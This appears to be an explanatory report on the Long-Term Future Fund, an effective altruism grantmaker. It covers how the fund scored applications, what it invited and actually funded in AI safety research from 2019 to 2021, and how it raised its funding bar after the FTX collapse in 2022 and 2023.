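# What the Long-Term Future Fund said it wanted to fund in AI safety, and what it funded

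## What the fund was and how it chose grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made small grants to people and new projects trying to reduce the risk of global catastrophe, above all from advanced artificial intelligence. It opened in February 2017 and closed in August 2026. It was one of several funds on EA Funds, a donation platform for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. When EA Funds announced a replacement, it counted more than 820 LTFF grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000. Many went to people who worked, or hoped to work, in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems.

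### From one manager to a part-time team

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that runs projects for the movement, set up EA Funds for donors who would rather defer to somebody better informed than research charities themselves. CEA's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) proposed four funds. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, would manage the one for the "long-run future". CEA thought he was a safe choice because, at worst, a donation would add to Open Philanthropy's own spending there.

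Beckstead's access to a large foundation's money also turned out to be a problem, since it left him with little use for a second, much smaller fund. Donors had given the LTFF $118,342 by the time of an early tally in EA Funds' *Update on Effective Altruism Funds*. The fund had made only one grant by mid-December 2017, and *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* criticized that pace. Beckstead had taken the job expecting to make grants he liked but could not make through Open Philanthropy. He explained in the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2018 *EA Funds* update that fewer of those grants came his way, and he stepped down.

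The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) replaced him with a team of five and scheduled three grant rounds a year. *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* gave mostly practical reasons: a team could put in more hours, write more about its decisions, and hear of more projects through its members' acquaintances. From 2021, people could apply at any time.

The fund's managers changed over time, but most of them worked on grants part-time. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF*, the fund deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations. This also left it very thinly staffed. One answer in Zhang's (2023) *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a question session for donors and applicants, gave the fund's capacity as about 1.5 full-time staff for some 250 grants a year.

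Open Philanthropy remained the largest single influence on the budget. It provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, according to *April 2023*, the payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In mid-2023 EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy would stop giving a fixed grant and instead add $2 to every $1 from other donors, for six months and up to $3.5 million per fund. Open Philanthropy also contributed to a separate budget for running costs. Its *EA Funds Operating Expenses 2025* (2025) records a contribution of $602,000, mainly for the salaries of operations staff.

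The fund's grants were heavily concentrated in time. Bergal and colleagues counted 327 grants in the sixteen months they covered, about two-fifths of all the grants the fund ever made.

### Why small grants mattered to newcomers

In 2017 few other funders made grants in AI safety, and the closing notice describes the LTFF as a well-known place where individuals could apply without an introduction, which mattered to people outside the right social circles. The size of the grants also mattered. EA Funds argued in 2026 that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs, that many large funders do not make grants so small, and that people who cannot get money in time take a safer option such as a PhD. EA Funds was raising money at the time, which gave it a reason to overstate the gap. But a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy had described much the same gap in the 2023 question session,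 saying that the foundation then had no open application for direct AI safety research and that perhaps 10% of the LTFF's better-rated applicants also applied to the foundation's programmes.

In this report, an independent researcher is someone who lives on a grant while doing research, without pay from an employer or university. An upskilling grant pays a person to learn skills the field needs. It may cover a course or provide a stipend, which is money for living costs over a fixed period. Bergal and colleagues list $7,500 for a university course in the mathematics of machine learning, and $5,300 for a mathematician at PhD level to spend three months learning machine learning and trying to replicate a published paper. Learning and research can be hard to separate. Kane Nicholson's $26,150, for instance, was for six months of "AI safety upskilling and research projects".

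The fund's managers did not consider independent work ideal. Joseph Bloom received $50,000 to study the internal workings of decision transformers, a type of neural network. Thomas Larsen, the manager who assessed his application, encouraged him to apply to AI safety organisations as well, because Larsen thought people were generally more productive inside one. Those jobs were hard to get, though, and Larsen thought that funding Bloom to continue alone would be a great use of money if he didn't get one. Much of the case for funding individuals was that the field had more promising people than jobs.

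Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, noted in the same report that grantees got no health insurance, office or operations support, and often had less financial security than employees. Managers commonly aimed to pay new and unproven grantees about 70% of what they would earn for similar work in industry. They were more likely to reduce a request that looked high than to raise one that looked low.

### One application, step by step

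The Long-Term Future Fund described its procedure in an August 2023 fundraising post. Each application went to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers might then score it too. If the average score was above the funding bar, the fund made the grant.

The fund rejected some applications at first reading, without a full assessment. In the sixteen months to April 2023, it accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50.0% excluding these desk rejections, which implies that it desk-rejected about a quarter of applications.

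Take an invented case. A physics graduate asks for $30,000 to spend six months learning machine learning. The principal investigator has spoken to her former supervisor, is impressed, and gives +4. Another manager finds the plan reasonable and gives +2.5. A third thinks she should apply for a job instead and gives +1.5. The average is

(4 + 2.5 + 1.5) / 3 = 2.67.

With a bar of 2.5, which is in the range the fund used, she gets the money. If the sceptical manager had scored her one point lower, at +0.5, the average would have been 2.33 and she would have got nothing.

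Averaging the votes lets one enthusiastic manager get a grant approved, within limits. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, describe a split over $99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that maintains websites for people entering the field. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant. Two other managers who looked at it closely were not convinced that it met the bar. There were worries that the group had taken on too many projects and that weak websites would put newcomers off. The managers voted and the grant passed. Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund leaned towards a grant when one manager was very excited and the others more neutral, on the theory that strong individual excitement is better than mild consensus at finding the rare project valuable enough to make up for the others. In a three-way vote with a bar of 2.5, however,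 a +5 and two zeros average only 1.67, so the grant fails. For it to pass, the other two scores must average at least +1.25.

The clearest account of what came after the vote is from a sister fund, the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, which some of the same people ran using the same scoring scale. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* says that approved grants go to reviewers who check matters outside the managers' expertise, especially charity law, and that almost all of them pass. Before scoring, the other managers read an assessment written by the principal investigator. The LTFF had not always decided by average score. In its April 2019 round, managers combined independent voting with discussion until they agreed, then sent the results to CEA as recommendations (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

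Even in the later years, other managers did not always score an application. By 2023 a single manager assessed most applications, with the chair as a second reviewer. For many applicants, the result therefore depended heavily on which manager happened to evaluate their application.

### What a score meant, and why the bar moved

The managers mostly used the scale to judge how likely an application was to reach the bar, so a +4 did not mean that a grant was twice as good as a +2. When an application was obviously above or below the bar, they did not score it carefully. A difference between 2.3 and 2.7 reflected some real thought, but one between 3.8 and 4.4, or between -1 and -3, probably reflected very little. Managers usually did not calculate a grant's impact either. They made an explicit estimate for 5 to 20% of grants, according to a guess in a reply under the forum copy of the April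 2023 report, posted by the Long-Term Future Fund (2023).

The bar depended partly on how much money the fund had. If the fund ranks all the applications in a six-month period by average score and adds up their costs from the top, the score at which the money runs out is the lowest bar it can afford. That bar falls when donations increase and rises when there are more or better applications. In the physics graduate's case, if the money lasts down to a score of 2.5, she gets a grant. If donors give a few hundred thousand dollars less, it might run out at 2.8, and the fund would reject her even though her application and its three scores are the same.

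The LTFF could have absorbed such swings with a large reserve, but chose not to build one. It smoothed its spending over months, so that donations from a good August could pay for grants in September, but in general it did not save from one year to the next. In the August 2023 post, its managers explained that they claimed no expertise in when money would be most useful, that they could not invest it as well as a large foundation could, and that donors had complained in the past about funds that left donations unspent. The policy seems defensible from a donor's side. For applicants, it meant that a refusal was weaker evidence against them than they might suppose, and that one year's decision was a poor guide to the next. The managers also said they would refuse any project they expected to do net harm, however much money they had to spend.

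### Three kinds of statement

People considering applying could read a lot of the fund managers' writing, though the managers wrote much of it for other readers.

Invitations to apply were broad. On the home page that carried its *Evaluation Process Update*, EA Funds said it was eager to fund "great ideas and great people", whether the applicant was an individual, an organisation or something else. A funder has good reason to write like this, since it is better to spend some time reading extra weak applications than to miss a strong one without knowing it. An invitation therefore shows what the fund would consider, but gives almost no indication of an applicant's chance of getting a grant.

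The fund's most informative public writing about its bar for grants appeared in fundraising posts, because there it had to tell donors what additional money would fund. That meant describing the marginal grant, the one the fund would make with slightly more money and refuse with slightly less. The managers wrote in the August 2023 post that it was mainly for donors. They advised grantseekers against tailoring applications to the projects it ranked highest, since they expected this to improve neither applicants' chances nor their work.

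Payout reports listed grants the fund had already made, with longer explanations for a few. These explanations are the best available evidence of how individual managers reasoned, but the managers did not pick typical cases. Zhang and colleagues chose grants they found interesting and hoped would help donors decide, and warned in a footnote that these were likely to be unrepresentative of the average grant and "certainly of our marginal grant". An applicant who compared herself with Robert Miles, whose AI safety videos typically drew 100,000 to 200,000 views, would have greatly overestimated the standard for getting a grant.

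Applicants had reason to read the invitations, which confirmed that they were eligible, the appeals, which gave the clearest picture of the bar, and the payout reports, which alone listed actual grantees and the sums they received. Some readers also used posts written for donors to judge their own plans. One commenter on the August 2023 post, writing from the perspective of software work in effective altruism, said it had moved them somewhat towards "it's a bad idea to fund me", and towards earning money to donate instead. Another hoped a sister fund would publish a similar post, to make it easier to rule out community projects that were not worth doing.

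### What the public record leaves out

Besides the reports, EA Funds kept a public grants database. An entry typically gives a name, a line about the purpose, an amount and a date. That is enough to check whether the fund ever paid for a given kind of work, and roughly how much.

The public list of grants is incomplete. In the sixteen months to April 2023, 52 grantees, about one in six, asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. Their grants totaled $1.41 million. In the following eleven months, 13 of 141 grantees asked for the same, and another 25 were listed without their names. Zhang had come to dislike anonymous grants somewhat. He suspected that some people asked for privacy merely because having a public funder was a nuisance, though at least one other manager disagreed. The one-line descriptions are also rough. The April 2023 report lists Solomon Sia's work on prediction market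 regulation at $71,000 in the write-ups and $138,000 in the table, with different descriptions.

The larger gap is that the public record contains no rejected applications. The payout reports give overall acceptance rates but don't break them down by type of request, and the lists of grants don't include scores. Readers can learn that the fund paid a mathematician $5,300 to learn machine learning, but not how many other mathematicians were turned down for the same thing or how close they came to being funded.

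## Invitations to apply, 2019 to 2021

While the LTFF still decided on applications in rounds, someone from the fund, usually fund manager Oliver Habryka, announced most deadlines in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, or on LessWrong, a related forum with a lot of writing on AI safety. Several of these posts quoted the same passage from the application form.

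Habryka posted the first notice of 2019 on 17 January, when the fund still belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism and had about $400,000 to give away. In the passage he quoted, the managers said they were particularly interested in individuals and small teams who were trying to get a project started, or who needed less money than existing funders usually gave. They put this at more than $10,000 and less than about $100,000. (For a hurried round in November 2018 they had put the upper figure at about $40,000.) They gave four examples of what an applicant might do, and added that the list was not exhaustive:

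- take a few months, perhaps over the summer, to work on an unsolved question in AI alignment or strategy, and share the results in some blog posts or videos;
- spend a few months building a web app that could remove an operations bottleneck at organisations working on existential risk;
- spend a few months learning a field to prepare for future work;
- spend a year testing an idea that could grow into an organisation.

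The first of these is independent research in AI safety, which includes alignment research (trying to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and strategy research (asking how AI will develop and what to do about it). The managers asked for blog posts rather than published papers. Only the third is about learning, and the fields they suggested were microeconomics and functional programming, a style of writing software. They didn't mention machine learning, so anyone who wanted to study it had to guess that it would count too.

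### The notices in order

| Posted | Deadline | Grant sizes mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2019 | 7 February 2019 | $10,000 to about $100,000 |
| 16 February 2019 | 24 February 2019 | More than $100,000 also welcome |
| 10 October 2019 | 11 October 2019 | $10,000 to about $100,000 |
| 1 February 2020 | 1 February 2020, a day later than planned | None |
| 11 June 2020 | 12 June 2020 | $10,000 to about $100,000 |
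| 15 September 2020 | 25 September, then 2 October 2020 | $1,000 to $250,000 |
| 13 February 2021 | 7 March 2021 | From $1,000 |
| 17 June 2021 | None | $1,000 to $500,000, or more |

There was also a round with a deadline of 28 June 2019, for which the fund used the same four examples.

Some of these posts were only reminders. In *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday (October 11th)*, Habryka (2019) wrote that 80% of applications in past rounds had arrived on the day of the deadline. He didn't know whether his reminders caused this, so he kept posting them. In January 2020 he forgot or skipped one, so he thought it fair to give people an extra day (*Long Term Future Fund Application closes tonight*, 2020).

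The repeated passage was sometimes out of date. *Long-Term Future Fund and EA Meta Fund applications open until June 12th* (2020) says that EA Funds had cut its minimum grant from $10,000 to $5,000 by the June 2020 round. Habryka's reminder on June 11, *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday (June 12th)* (2020), still gave the old minimum. Anyone who needed $6,000 and read only the reminder would have thought the request too small.

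The longer notices also set out what the fund probably could not pay for. Under rules that CEA had clarified after the first round of 2019, the fund could support self-study that led to skills or research that would benefit other people, but not self-development that mainly benefited the applicant, because charity law requires the public benefit of a grant to outweigh the private one. Applicants who wanted funding for upskilling therefore had to explain what they would do with the skills. The fund also could not support someone with a list of possible projects, and would ask them to pick one.

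### The February 2019 donation

A large gift arrived after the February 2019 round had closed. On 16 February, Habryka (2019) announced in *Major Donation* that the gift had more than doubled the available money, to about $1.2 million. That was more than the LTFF had given away in its entire history. He gave people until 24 February to apply.

Habryka thought the gift meant the fund could consider larger teams, longer projects and seed money for new organisations, as well as many more small grants. He was personally interested in requests above $100,000, though he could not speak for the other managers, and he suggested that people who had already applied might want to ask for more. His examples in *Major Donation* included a small team working on one important question in AI alignment, and another building software for existential risk researchers.

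The grants that followed were less ambitious than this. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the payout report for the round, puts the gift at about $715,000 and lists 21 grants totalling $875,150. The only grant above $100,000 was a $150,000 donation to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an established organisation that teaches reasoning skills. Twelve of the 21 were for $30,000 or less. Anthony Aguirre asked for $150,000 to expand Metaculus, a forecasting website, and received $70,000. Habryka's main worry was that nobody worked on it full-time.

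On these figures the managers left roughly $325,000 unspent. They ran out of proposals they wanted to fund, at the sizes requested, before they ran out of money. New money therefore makes a grant easier for applicants to get only as far as the managers are willing to lower their bar. A week may also have been too short for anyone to put together a good proposal for a new team.

### A broader invitation

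By September 2020 the fund was trying harder to reach people who ruled themselves out. Jonas Vollmer (2020), who ran EA Funds at the time, wrote in *Apply to EA Funds now* that he and his colleagues sometimes met people who had not applied because they expected to be rejected, and that some of them later applied and got a grant. He lowered the minimum to $1,000, raised the usual maximum from $100,000 to $250,000, and expanded the list of examples to seven.

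The fund added three examples of what it would consider supporting. One covered scholarships and top-up money for students and PhD candidates, along with payments that freed academics from teaching. Another was support for someone doing an unpaid internship relevant to a career in improving the long-term future. The third was a larger project or new organisation. The fund kept independent research on an open alignment problem on the list.

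In November 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund reported that the next round had attracted three times as many applications as the one before, and twice as many high-quality ones, judged by the managers' average scores. If both figures are right, the proportion of strong applications fell by about a third. The managers supported ten projects with up to $355,000 in total, and made one further grant of up to $150,000 outside the round. Other things changed that year, so the increase cannot be attributed to the wording of the notice alone. But one would expect a broad invitation to bring in more good projects and lead to more refusals, as happened here.

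Asya Bergal, who became the fund's chair in early 2021, explained in a forum comment why she rejected applications that were not obvious misfits. Her most common reason was that the project would not be valuable enough for the long-term future even if the applicant did it well. Her second most common reason was doubt that the applicant could do it well. She had turned down people who wanted to answer a question she thought unimportant, and people whose earlier research on similar topics did not seem very good. She had also turned down projects that would be good only if done exceptionally well, when the applicant had neither a track record nor a reference she trusted.

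Bergal thought small changes to a proposal would rarely have fixed this, because many of these applicants needed a different project or someone to direct them, and the fund's managers had no time to provide that. She thought many people could probably do useful work with resources and direction that the community could not supply. The notices did not indicate how much depended on whether the manager agreed with the applicant's choice of question.

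### Disagreement about independent research

The managers also disagreed about how long anyone should work alone when they answered questions on the forum from 4 to 7 December 2020. One person had noticed that few individuals received a second or third grant, and worried that people would go back to safer work at universities or established organisations when their money ran out.

Adam Gleave, one of the managers, replied that most grants to individuals were for career changes or single projects, so he did not expect most of them to lead to renewals. The fund did renew some, and had just given new grants to Robert Miles, whom it first funded in April 2019, and Joe Collman, whom it first funded in November 2019. The standard tended to be higher for a renewal than for a first grant, because the fund was willing to try things that would probably fail but did not want to fund them again if they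 did.

Gleave argued that grants to individuals could help them get hired. He thought employers were reasonably cautious, because firing people is bad for morale and interns need a lot of supervision, so they turned down some candidates who might have been excellent. A grant would let such a person build a portfolio, which would make them a safer hire. He was much less keen on independent work as a permanent arrangement. He thought it was hard to do great work independently, and he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. He added that some of his colleagues worried more about perverse incentives inside established organisations, especially academia, and were therefore more willing to fund people outside them.

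Linda Linsefors, who was trying to build looser networks of researchers, objected that there were not enough jobs. She argued that entry-level positions in AI safety were so competitive that failing to get one was not strong evidence that a person could not have done the job well. Bergal agreed, and said this was one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Gleave largely agreed too. He often saw PhD applicants rejected whom he was sure a programme would have accepted a few years earlier, and he was happy to fund such people until they could get hired. But he did not want a large fraction of the field's researchers to stay independent for the long term, because an organisation gives people structure and mentorship. If organisations were growing too slowly, he would rather help them grow faster. He said he might change his mind if independent researchers formed flourishing communities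 of their own.

Linsefors answered that there was already a proof of concept, since the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had no AI safety mentors and less support than independent researchers had in 2020. She described an organisation as, in a way, just a collaboration of formerly independent researchers that had solidified.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks mentors are necessary, but a weaker one to Gleave, who thought one of two options was usually better. The founders are also people for whom working alone turned out well. Nobody in the discussion knew how many others had tried the same thing and given up, which they would need to know to judge how a typical newcomer would do. Her point about the number of jobs seems stronger to me, and it is the one the managers accepted.

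Habryka said that three organisations costing $500,000 a year each would have used almost the whole budget, and he did not want to give up the small grants to pay for them. He also thought the managers lacked the time to evaluate larger organisations properly every year. He preferred to fund projects early, rather like a venture investor, and then help them find other funders. An independent researcher's first grant therefore came with no promise of a second, and ideally the researcher would have a job or another source of money by the time it ended.

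The argument resumed in June 2021, when a forum user called the managers sceptical of independent researchers. Habryka disagreed, saying he knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many. He did think that certain people could waste a lot of time on independent research and have a bad experience, but he was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school. Vollmer replied that he believed the LTFF's highest-rated grant ever had gone to an independent researcher. The managers were hesitant about people who might do much better in an organisation.

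### Applications at any time

In February 2021 Vollmer published a second notice titled *Apply to EA Funds now* (2021), with deadlines for the next two years, up to October 2022. He also offered anonymised grants in it, which mattered to people who did not want a future employer to read about their funding. Four months later he dropped the deadlines.

The fund had described its applications as "rolling" since mid-2019, but this only meant the form stayed open. Someone who missed a deadline usually waited about four months for the next round. On 17 June, Vollmer (2021), in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!*, replaced the rounds with a target of 21 days for most decisions and 42 days for all of them. The money would take another one to six weeks to arrive, typically three and a half. He gave a range of $1,000 to $500,000, or more in some cases, and listed student scholarships and "career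 exploration" among the things the fund paid for. Josh Jacobson, who had received LTFF money, welcomed the change in a comment, saying he knew of people who would have applied but found no round open and moved on to work they considered less valuable.

The new system made it harder for applicants to judge their chances. Under the old one, a payout report followed each round. In December 2021 another commenter pointed out that the fund's website showed no report later than April. Vollmer answered that the managers had made dozens of grants since then and that the reports were late. So for much of 2021 people could apply at any time, but the examples they could compare themselves with were at least several months old.

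The fund was also giving out more money. On 29 March 2021, Bergal told donors in *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* that the fund expected to approve $1.5 million to $2 million in the current round, three to four times as much as in any of the previous five rounds. Of 129 applications, the managers had desk-rejected 33 and were assessing the other 96, and she guessed they would fund 20 to 30. In May the fund reported 27 grants since November, worth $1,650,795, which was close to her forecast. The average grant was about $61,000, compared with about $42,000 in April 2019.

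Did this mean an easier standard? Bergal compared the round with April 2019, when, she wrote, the fund had received 91 applications and funded 13, for a total of $875,150. The payout report has the same total but 21 grants. The difference changes the answer:

13 / 91 = 14%, whereas 21 / 91 = 23%.

Bergal forecast 20 to 30 grants from 129 applications in 2021, or 16% to 23%. An applicant's chances had improved if the earlier total was 13 grants, but were the same or somewhat worse if it was 21, which matches the published list. When people asked whether standards had fallen, Bergal said she didn't think so, because she believed the previous team would have made similar decisions on the same applications. The acceptance rates are consistent with that but don't settle it, because the applications may have been better or worse than before.

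### The grants of April 2019 and April 2020

The April 2019 report fully describes all 21 grants and gives their sizes, so it is useful for checking whether the grants matched the invitation. The notice was accurate about size, since every grant except CFAR's was between $10,000 and $100,000. Most grants also matched the preference for individuals and small projects, though CFAR and two other organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Ought, received a total of $250,000, or 29% of the money.

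Six grants went to individuals for AI safety research or for learning:

| Grantee | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nikhil Kunapuli | $30,000 | Safe exploration and robustness, studied through biological systems |
| Anand Srinivasan | $30,000 | A way to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent |
| David Girardo | $30,000 | Mathematical foundations for hierarchical abstractions |
| Tegan McCaslin | $30,000 | AI forecasting and strategy |
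| Alex Turner | $30,000 | Thesis research on limiting an AI system's side effects |
| Orpheus Lummis | $10,000 | Learning current AI methods and AI safety before a PhD |

Four of these are independent researchers in the strict sense. Turner is a borderline case because he was a PhD student who lived on a teaching assistantship and wanted to spend his teaching time on alignment instead. Connor Flexman also received $20,000 for independent research with a collaborator, but the one-line description doesn't give the subject. That makes four or five research grants, worth $120,000 to $150,000, and one grant for learning. The fund paid for both kinds of work in its examples, but it spent at least twelve times as much on research as on learning.

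The reasons for these grants are less encouraging for an outsider than the notice was. Alex Zhu, then a fund manager, recommended the first three. He found their directions promising and wrote of each man that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked, which is evidence that a stranger with an equally good idea could not have offered him. Zhu disclosed that Srinivasan had been chief technology officer of a company the two of them founded, and researchers at MIRI were to assess the quality of all three projects.

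Habryka also considered McCaslin's personal history. She had recently left AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and he wanted her to have enough money to find the right place without taking the first job available. He argued that it took fewer resources to help people who had already earned trust in the field move within it than to help newcomers, who would need years to earn that trust. He had read only a little of her research and did not base his recommendation on it. If she applied again in six months for more solo research, he would want to read much more. Her application also left open which of several projects she would pursue, which could have been a problem once CEA clarified its rule against lists.

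Turner is the best example of somebody who became known through public work. He read and reviewed many mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, asked people there what to study, and started on an open problem long before he had covered the recommended background. He proposed a way to measure an AI system's impact, so that a machine told to make paperclips would make a few thousand and stop. Habryka thought this line of research was very unlikely to help with the core problems, but he supported the grant because he admired how Turner worked and because other researchers he trusted were excited about the results. He thought that without their endorsement he would not have recommended the grant, or would have recommended a smaller one.

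Habryka was less sure about the grant to Lummis than about any other he recommended that round. He did not know Lummis well and had not had time to look into the positive reviews he had heard, although the fund had paid for an earlier event that Lummis ran. Because the grant was small, he was comfortable with fewer checks. He supported paying people to study partly because a student on a conventional academic path might go straight into making AI systems more capable, which he generally thought harmful, and some free time could let them think about safety first. In 2020, Gleave attributed the same worry about academic incentives to some of his colleagues.

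The pattern was similar over the next year. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) includes a grant to Stag Lynn to build technical skills for AI safety. The fund's *April 2020* (2020) covers 13 grants totalling $488,350, at least two of which went to individuals for the kinds of work in the notices. Sofia Jativa Vega received $7,700, less than the $10,000 minimum of the year before, to develop a research project on inferring people's mental models from their behaviour. Tushant Jha received $40,000 for work on AI alignment and long-term strategy combined with "up-skilling and career transition".

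The fund gave some money to learners in each of these three rounds, but Jha's grant, the largest with a known amount, also paid for research. By July 2021 the fund was making much smaller grants for training too. The Longterm Wiki, which copies entries from the grants database, lists $1,600 for Fabio Haenel to attend a two-week summer school on science diplomacy. That request would have been too small for any round in 2019.

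## How the bar rose in 2022 and 2023, and what applicants were told

Until November 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund's bar for funding a grant was an average score of about 2.0. The managers then raised it to 2.5, and in July 2023 to 2.9. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, which the fund published in August 2023, gives all three figures. Most people who applied in the nine months before it came out probably did not know that the bar had changed.

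Zhang said in a forum comment that the managers raised the bar in November because they thought there was less money for long-term causes in general, and in July because they were worried about running out of money themselves.

### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, the LTFF's first manager, helped run it. The Future Fund had made grants worth about $100 million by the time FTX collapsed that November, according to the forum's page *Future Fund*. By comparison, the LTFF gave away about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023.

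People who had relied on the Future Fund now needed other funding. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh (2023) traced the LTFF's new bar to an estimate Bergal made after looking at funding gaps across the whole field. (EAIF is the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund for projects that build up the effective altruism movement.) Raising the bar on these grounds makes sense even for a fund that has lost no money. A project that scores 2.1 may be worth funding when stronger projects can find money elsewhere, but it is harder to justify when some of those stronger projects have just lost their funding.

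Bergal and colleagues reported that Bergal applied the new bar, half a point higher, to the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022 and found that the fund would not have made 28% of them. Those grants had average scores between 2.0 and 2.5.

Bergal assumed that the managers' ratings were consistent over time, which is doubtful. Since they scored applications with the bar in mind, a manager who was mildly in favour of a project might have given it 2.2 in the summer of 2022 and 2.6 a year later. If managers adjusted their scores this way, the higher bar excluded fewer than 28% of grants.

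The half-point rise mattered most to people early in their careers. Zhang described a common kind of borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a highly selective university who showed some evidence of interest and ability, but nothing exceptional, and wanted money for independent research or a course. He thought the median application of this kind would have scored just above the old bar of 2.0 and a bit below 2.5.

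### More applications and fewer donations

The fund received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. At those rates, it received about 1,190 between January 2022 and April 2023:

12 × 69 + 4 × 90 = 1,188.

The 327 grants the fund paid out in those months would be about 28% of that total, below its published acceptance rate of 37.4%. The managers did not explain the difference, but undecided and withdrawn applications could account for some of it.

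The managers also thought the applications were getting better. In August 2023 they estimated that funding everything that scored at least 2.0 would take about $7.5 million over six months, more than the fund had spent in any six months before November 2022. Even if FTX had survived and donors had kept giving as before, the managers would probably have had to raise the bar somewhat.

Donations to the LTFF fell after 2022. The fund received $7.4 million that year, according to Zhang and Parikh, with about 40% coming from Open Philanthropy. Other donors gave roughly $4.4 million, or $370,000 a month. By the summer of 2023, EA Funds expected only about $120,000 a month from the public. This suggests a drop of around two-thirds, though the comparison is rough because the 2022 figure may include gifts from institutions. The fund had also given away more in 2022 than it took in, which reduced its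 reserves.

Zhang and Parikh attributed much of the decline to the FTX crash, which had left other organisations short of money too, and part of it to a bad year for technology shares and cryptocurrency. Some cautious donors may also have held back because the LTFF was legally part of Effective Ventures, a charity that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. In the discussion *The EA Infrastructure Fund seems to have paused its grantmaking*, apparently from December 2022, one commenter worried that FTX's creditors might reclaim donations that Effective Ventures had received from FTX, and that money meant for EA Funds might not be safe from such a claim. The commenter had no inside information and was describing a worst case, but had decided not to donate through the charity that year.

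By 3 July 2023 the LTFF had $992,870.53 in reserve. It had been spending about $1 million a month in the spring to keep the bar at 2.5, so this was about a month's grants. Zhang wrote in August that there was about $1.8 million in the bank, but the managers had already promised some of it to grantees.

### The grants on hold

The managers responded by putting some grants on hold. Bergal and colleagues describe this as a temporary measure affecting roughly the bottom 40% of grants above the current bar. Bergal expected to make several of these grants once the fund had raised more money. She also expected the bar to move more often and to depend more on individual donations.

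The managers did not explain how the hold related to the increase in the bar from 2.5 to 2.9. If the grants on hold were those that scored between 2.5 and 2.9, the hold and the increase were the same policy, which would fit the dates.

Combined with the November increase, the effect was large. Take 100 applications just like the ones the fund accepted in the earlier part of 2022. About 72 would have passed the 2.5 bar, and the fund would have paid about 60% of those without delay:

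100 × 0.72 × 0.60 = 43.

This suggests that more than half of the successful applicants of early 2022 would have been refused or left waiting indefinitely in the summer of 2023. The estimate is rough because it assumes that scores above the bar had the same spread in both years.

Some applicants did not know why they were waiting. In a comment on the forum copy of the April 2023 report, one reader asked whether the fund had notified the applicants whose grants were on hold. The reader had just spoken to an applicant who did not know about the hold, and suspected that this applicant was affected. Another person wrote that they had applied at the end of April, had emailed twice in four months without an answer, and did not know what this meant for their application. The fund apologised to this second person for the long delay and the missed emails, and told them to expect an email explaining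 the situation.

Two cases do not show how many people the fund failed to tell, but an applicant could easily have mistaken a hold for ordinary slowness. The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. The average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited a very long time.

### What applicants could find out

There is no known public notice of the November increase from before August 2023, although there may have been one in an email or newsletter. The closest is a reply Parikh wrote in the December 2022 discussion about the EA Infrastructure Fund, though he did not mention a higher bar. Someone had heard that the fund had paused its grants, and an organisation called High Impact Engineers confirmed that it was still waiting for money approved in September. Parikh answered that EA Funds was still evaluating applications and paying grantees,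 but more slowly than usual, especially for large grants. He asked people who needed a decision within two weeks to email him, and he pointed them to Open Philanthropy as another source of money.

Open Philanthropy was more direct with its own applicants. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, its invitation to people who had lost money because of FTX, the foundation said it expected its bar to rise and warned them not to assume they would get a grant.

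The LTFF might have shared similar news in its payout reports, but it published none in this period. Bergal had stopped requiring them because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Bergal's account of her years as chair, acknowledged that the wider community had fairly little insight into how the fund was operating. But she had changed the application form. It used to warn people with urgent requests that the fund "may or may not" have the capacity to answer in time. By August 2023 it told them that the fund was low on capacity and encouraged them to apply elsewhere too. So applicants had some warning about delays, but apparently none about the standard they had to meet.

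One forum writer, who was not a grantmaker, reported that grantmakers had been saying in casual conversation that grants for upskilling and training junior people now made much less sense to them, and that asking for less money might improve an applicant's chances. This report was second-hand and not specifically about the LTFF, but it was more useful to a newcomer than anything the LTFF had published about its bar since the collapse of FTX.

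The fund then published a lot within a few weeks.

| What changed | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Slower decisions and payments | Late 2022 | December 2022, in a forum reply |
| Bar rises from 2.0 to 2.5 | November 2022 | The rise by 2 August 2023, the figures by 11 August |
| About 40% of grants above the bar go on hold | By early August 2023 | By 2 August 2023 |
| Bar rises to 2.9 | July 2023 | By 11 August 2023 |
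| Matching replaces guaranteed money from Open Philanthropy | August 2023 | Early August 2023 |
| The fund appeals for $2.7 million in donations | 29 August 2023 | The same day |
| The fund describes itself as no longer very short of money | 13 September 2023 | The same day |
| Donors use up the match | By 21 December 2023 | 21 December 2023 |

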